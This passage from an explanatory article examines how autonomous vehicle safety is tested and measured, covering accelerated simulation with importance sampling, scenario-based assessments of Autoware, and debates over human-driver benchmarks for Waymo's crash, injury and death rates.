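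Training the network is difficult because most moments of driving contain no information about crashes, and these far outnumber the few that do. The researchers call this the "curse of rarity", and Liu and Feng later wrote a separate article on it, *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The 2023 solution was to delete the uncritical moments from the training data. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, describes this as removing the long spans in which other road users behave as expected. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

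The 2016 article is the first reference in the *Nature* paper. Feng and colleagues cite it for the mileage requirement and the human crash rate of 1.9 per million miles.

They also checked the method more thoroughly than the earlier studies had, using 234 million ordinary simulated drives of 400 metres and 3.15 million accelerated ones. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the accelerated drives, but after weighting, the two overall crash rates agreed, as did the rates for each type of crash. The researchers then tested a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks with virtual traffic.

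| Experiment | Event | Ordinary sampling | Accelerated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, simulated | Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,800 times |
| Lane changes, simulated | Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 times |
| Car following, simulated | Conflict | 1.07 million runs | 3,260 runs | 330 times |
| Car following, simulated | Crash | 430 million runs | 3,840 runs | 112,000 times |
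| Two-lane highway, 400 metres, simulated | Crash | 190 million runs | 91,000 runs | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | Crash | 1.7 million runs | 1,800 runs | 940 times |
| Mcity track, real car and virtual traffic | Crash | 21 million runs | 117 runs | 180,000 times |

These studies used looser statistical standards than Kalra and Paddock. Ding Zhao's group accepted 80% confidence, which takes about 41 crashes under ordinary sampling instead of the 96 needed to meet Kalra and Paddock's standard. Feng's group accepted a 30% margin at 90% confidence, which takes about 30. Matching Kalra and Paddock's standard would require roughly two to three times as many runs, but the reductions in the last column would stay about the same.

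Feng and colleagues also encountered the toy example's problem in practice. When they trained the network on tests it was generating, it produced more and more crashes, but the resulting test environment underestimated the true crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate sampler that never changed. They could detect the error because they had millions of ordinary drives for comparison. For a very safe vehicle, that comparison would require the enormous number of runs the method is supposed to avoid.

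None of these experiments estimated a death rate. Ding Zhao's group got injury rates by applying a standard formula to the speed of each simulated impact, and Feng's group sorted crashes by impact speed. Death rates were the hardest to establish in Kalra and Paddock's analysis, and accelerated testing can't estimate them well without a reliable model of crash severity.

### Tests modelled on a driving exam

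Scenario-based testing puts the vehicle through a fixed list of situations instead of trying to reproduce ordinary traffic. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues, who include several of the *Nature* authors, proposed a behavioural safety assessment with two parts, a scenario-based test and an accelerated traffic simulation. They cite the 2016 article for the claim that ordinary testing could take hundreds of millions of miles.

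Liu and colleagues revised the assessment in October 2026. The scenario half covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. They chose these skills from an existing library to suit city driving and to cover the main kinds of collision, which account for 63.3% of the crashes reported in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021. They do not present the list as complete.

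Each skill becomes a set of test cases. A cut-in, for example, depends on the gap between the cars and their relative speed, and the researchers took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They graded the cases by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers brake. They discarded the trivial and impossible cases and sampled the rest, more densely where the risk was higher. The vehicle attempts each case three times, and if it collides in any attempt, it fails the whole skill.

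Nobody can test every combination of gap and speed, so a pass should mean more than success in the sampled cases. Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and that this range of similar cases shrinks as the cases get harder. Their 95% confidence in a pass depends on this assumption. The figure describes coverage of the possible cases without weighting them by how often they occur on the road. A pass therefore gives no crash rate, and a vehicle could pass the tests for all 14 skills and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

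The researchers also ran the test on Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software in the *Nature* study. It passed 6 of the 14 skills in both the 2025 and 2026 results, but not the same six. Cut-ins and drifting vehicles in the same direction went from fail to pass, while unprotected left turns and merging into a roundabout went from pass to fail. The number of test cases had changed for three of those four skills, which suggests that whether the software passes can depend heavily on which cases the tester samples.

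Some failures were in easy situations. In 2026 the software hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of attempts. In one 2025 case the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away, a distance the researchers graded as low risk, but the car braked late and weakly.

### Failures that nobody listed

A fixed list cannot include failures its writers have not imagined, and developers can tune a vehicle to do well on a known test. The other half of the group's assessment is meant to address these problems. It simulates laps of the Mcity track in random traffic and uses importance sampling to make other drivers' mistakes more common. After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver.

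The laps also exposed a fault that the scenario test had missed. The software replanned its path and then got stuck when another car edged into a small roundabout at one specific relative position, but not at others close to it. The developers fixed the fault after the group reported it. The discovery is good evidence for testing in continuous traffic, and it casts doubt on the assumption that passing at one position means the software will cope at nearby ones.

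The simulation will also tend to undersample situations that people handle easily and the software does not, like the crashes below −4 in the toy example. This is because the sampler uses a model of a human driver, in place of the vehicle under test, to estimate how likely each move by another driver is to cause a crash. Liu and colleagues include a setting meant to limit the effect of errors in these estimates.

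Autoware.Universe also crashed too often to show whether the acceleration is reliable for vehicles safe enough to need it. It crashed about once every 330 miles, so about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have measured its crash rate to within 20%. The same precision would take about 32 million miles for a vehicle as safe as the average human driver.

### How far to trust the simulator

The weights in importance sampling correct the results back to f, which is itself a model. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased in the sense that they match those from ordinary simulated traffic. This does not establish that simulated traffic matches real traffic.

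Liu's group compares crash rates as evidence that its simulator is realistic. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan crash 3.00 times. But the group had used the same Michigan records to set how often simulated drivers make mistakes, so the match shows that the adjustment worked and is not an independent test of the simulator. The group had no real-world data to compare with for traffic density, speed and waiting times at lights. Even a perfect match on human crashes would not show whether people behave the same way around a driverless car.

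The simulated tests of Autoware.Universe also skipped perception, since the researchers gave the software the exact position of every object. The tests therefore could not show whether a car would fail to see a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues describe the gap between simulation and reality as one of the biggest challenges for their method, and suggest adding simulated sensor data and better models of human behaviour. The tests covered only city roads with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and without rain or snow.

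Testing a real car on a track removes some of these problems, but it is slow. The group tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in two of the 14 scenarios, using dummies mounted on robotic platforms. The car passed all ten cases. The researchers intended only to show that such tests are feasible. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence.

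The group's own simulated crash rates vary widely. The *Nature* paper's figure of 21 million ordinary runs for the Mcity track implies about one crash per 700,000 runs, while the later assessment found one crash per 330 miles on the same site. The two rates would match only if each run in the earlier study were less than three feet long. The studies used different versions of Autoware and different models of human drivers, so the software may have performed differently, but the results alone don't show how much of the gap came from worse driving software and how much from a harsher simulator.

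## Disputes over the comparison with human drivers

Kalra and Paddock's mileages also depend on which human drivers are used as the benchmark, which kind of failure is counted, and how much safer than people the vehicles are assumed to be. Kalra and Paddock took their rates for human drivers from national figures for all vehicles and treated each rate as a known, fixed number.

Six days after RAND's announcement, safety engineers were arguing about these choices on a mailing list. Peter Bishop (2016) suggested in the thread *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that testers could count crashes instead of deaths, because driverless cars would still have the seat belts and air bags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. From RAND's graph, he estimated that this would take about 1 million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Martyn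 Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human-driven cars. Kalra and Paddock added a similar condition to the journal version.

Waymo has since driven far enough to do what Bishop proposed. Most of the disagreement is now about Thomas's condition.

### Which human drivers

Kalra and Paddock used a benchmark of 1.90 reported crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026) used 4.06 for human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers.

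Most of the gap between 1.90 and 4.06 comes from a difference in units. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own vehicles and their miles, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo illustrates this with national figures for 2022, when 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles. Those figures give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

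The rest of the gap comes mainly from location and road type. Teoh and colleagues left out interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period. City streets generally have more crashes per mile than those roads.

Waymo's rate in the IIHS study was 1.28 per million miles, which is 33% below the 2016 benchmark of 1.90, 61% below 3.3 and 68% below 4.06. An analyst who used the 2016 benchmark unchanged would therefore find only about half the reduction. The mismatch also made Kalra and Paddock's crash test stricter than necessary. With a benchmark of 3.3, the test would require 0.9 million crash-free miles instead of 1.6 million.

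The choice of streets can greatly affect the comparison, even within one city. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Waymo uses county-level benchmarks that its researchers, Scanlon and colleagues, published in 2024. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

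With the same correction for unreported injuries, the IIHS injury rates for human drivers are close to Waymo's benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the corrected IIHS figure is about 1.9. Waymo's own rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. Much of Waymo's reported advantage in San Francisco therefore depends on how it weights by location, although such weighting is the better approach in principle because dense streets have more crashes.

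Treating the human crash rate as exactly known has little effect on the estimated uncertainty. Waymo took one of its earlier results, 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and recalculated the uncertainty with human benchmarks based on different distances. Once the benchmark covered more than 100 million miles, the interval barely changed, because nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller fleet. The San Francisco question is about which miles to include, so more human data would not settle it.

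Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to ask either how people actually drive or how well they could drive. But only the first question can be answered from ordinary crash and mileage records, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

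Insurance data allow a comparison that accounts for the age of the cars. Jang summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), who found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. These claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% lower than those for drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

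Professional drivers might be a closer match for a robotaxi. In 2023, Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a benchmark from human ride-hail driving, and Teoh and colleagues describe their own results as consistent with it. Waymo objects that no public data on taxi or ride-hail drivers cover enough types of crashes for outsiders to check the comparison.

A report by Impact NYC concluded that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects this conclusion. The claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figures to June 2026, which work out to about one serious crash per 90 million miles. For it to be true, New York's for-hire drivers would need a significantly lower rate.

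### Crashes and injuries

Until June 2025, American companies had to report any contact their automated vehicles had with another object, however slight. By contrast, about half of all crashes by human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Comparing the two sets of reports directly would make automated vehicles look much worse than they are.

Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that were not on public roads, were not crashes or happened when a person was driving. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%) and counted the maybes as crashes. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of the 159.

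| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

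The Austin result means very little because it rests on two crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. San Francisco's interval is also wide, from about 4% to 58% lower. The overall estimate is much more precise, with an interval of 60% to 75% lower. The mix of cities has little effect on it, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the reduction from 68% to 67%.

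Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but some of this reduction is unrelated to driving skill. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, whereas 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, so fewer people were at risk. The effect appears modest. With crashes of unknown severity counted as injury crashes for both groups, Waymo's rate was 75% lower. It would have been about 66% lower if the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes did.

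Waymo's larger dataset covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in five cities through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag result is further evidence that empty cars are not the main reason for the lower injury rate.

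Waymo gives the 95% reduction as 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so one or two missing reports would noticeably change the result.

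These comparisons count crashes regardless of who caused them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in a technology newsletter, reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or deployed an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is also smallest in this type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and chance could explain the 40% difference. The article's crash descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, so they are weaker evidence of who was to blame than of which vehicle hit the other.

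A Waymo can also contribute to a crash without being hit. In October 2025 one took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this because it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Police databases do not list untouched vehicles as involved, so counting only contact crashes makes the two sets of data match. But it also excludes a kind of harm that driverless cars might cause more often than people do, by stopping in unusual places.

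### What outside experts accept

In RAND's 2016 announcement, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety*, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability". Eight years later, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that over 7.1 million miles, the company's driverless cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

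Paddock's remark is right about deaths, since human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.1 deaths in 10 million miles. It is also right about small reductions in crashes, since detecting a 20% reduction takes 65 million miles. But it is too broad, because an exact test for a 55% reduction requires only about 8 million miles even with the 2016 crash benchmark, and half that with the IIHS one.

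The dispute has continued despite the statistics. In January, Zipper (2026) wrote in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open and that cities had better ways to prevent deaths anyway. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposite view, although one person interviewed for it conceded that the analysis would be "more credible if it didn't come from Waymo".

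The IIHS study, published that July, partly answers this objection. The researchers chose their own benchmark and judged the crashes themselves. They still needed Waymo's mileage, which the company publishes voluntarily, and two of them had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. They could not calculate crash rates for any other company. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 50 crashes serious enough to count, but no comparable record of its mileage was available outside the company.

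According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey was satisfied that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", but he added that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues caution that their result may not hold in new cities or for other companies, and that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a fleet safe.

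Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, goes further and calls Waymo's claims "overstated". He thinks it will take years to know the net effect at scale. Until then, he expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident, and to be especially unforgiving when they endanger schoolchildren. The IIHS and insurance results make it hard to believe that Waymo's advantage in ordinary crashes is an artefact of its own analysis. Koopman's doubts are stronger for other companies and for deaths.

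### How large an improvement

The best-known figure in the 2016 study, 11 billion miles, assumes that autonomous vehicles cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. If the true reduction in deaths were as large as Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes, the test would require far fewer miles.

Kalra and Paddock's formula is unreliable for improvements as large as 80%. It gives 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million that a fleet with no deaths needs.

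An exact test uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The tester chooses the largest number of deaths with which the fleet can still pass, then finds the shortest distance that gives 95% confidence and 80% power. The table applies this test to the 2016 benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| True improvement | Kalra and Paddock's formula | Exact test | Deaths allowed |
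|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 billion miles | 1.78 billion miles | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

Showing that automated vehicles have a fatality rate 80% lower than human drivers would take 578 million miles by an exact calculation, about a twentieth of the 11 billion that "Driving to Safety" gives for a 20% improvement. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its total would reach 578 million around the end of 2027.

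An 80% reduction in injury crashes does not establish an 80% reduction in deaths. A cautious robotaxi avoids speeding and drunk driving, which cause many deaths, but it cannot stop a speeding driver from hitting it at a red light. Waymo's best evidence on deaths is a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging but subject to the usual doubts about simulated crashes.

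### Deaths so far

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At least two people died in crashes involving its driverless cars before the end of June 2026. In January 2025, an SUV drove at high speed into vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls this the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and then died after another car struck him, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.

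Waymo's count of serious crashes suggests that there were few other fatal crashes, if any. Its city figures imply two crashes with a serious injury or death in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. If these three include the two known fatal crashes, at most one other could have been fatal. The count could still omit a fatal crash if Waymo had not obtained the police report or if the crash happened outside the area covered.

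Over 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles with no deaths, 1.75 with one, 2.32 with two and 2.86 with three. Even with no deaths, the bound would therefore have been slightly above the 2016 benchmark of 1.09. With two deaths, Waymo's measured rate is 0.74, below the benchmark, but the upper bound is more than twice the benchmark.

These bounds assume that deaths are independent, but one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes is safer, and it gives the same number here because each known fatal crash killed one person.

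The national death rate is also a poor match for city streets, and it has the same problem of units as the crash rate. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes one death, although two cars were in a fatal crash. In the four cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet with a rate 80% lower would be expected to have about 1.2 fatal crashes in Waymo's mileage, so two would be unsurprising. Starting from the national rate, the expected number is 0.6, and two would be somewhat unlikely.

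Waymo's bound of 2.32 is just above this city rate. With no further fatal crashes, the fleet would have needed about 286 million miles to bring the bound below the city rate, a distance it probably reached in the summer of 2026. But CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August after a car knocked him into a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting this as a third fatal crash raises the required distance to about 352 million miles for the city rate and 711 million for the national rate. The death is counted even though it began with another driver's mistake, because the human benchmark includes such deaths too.
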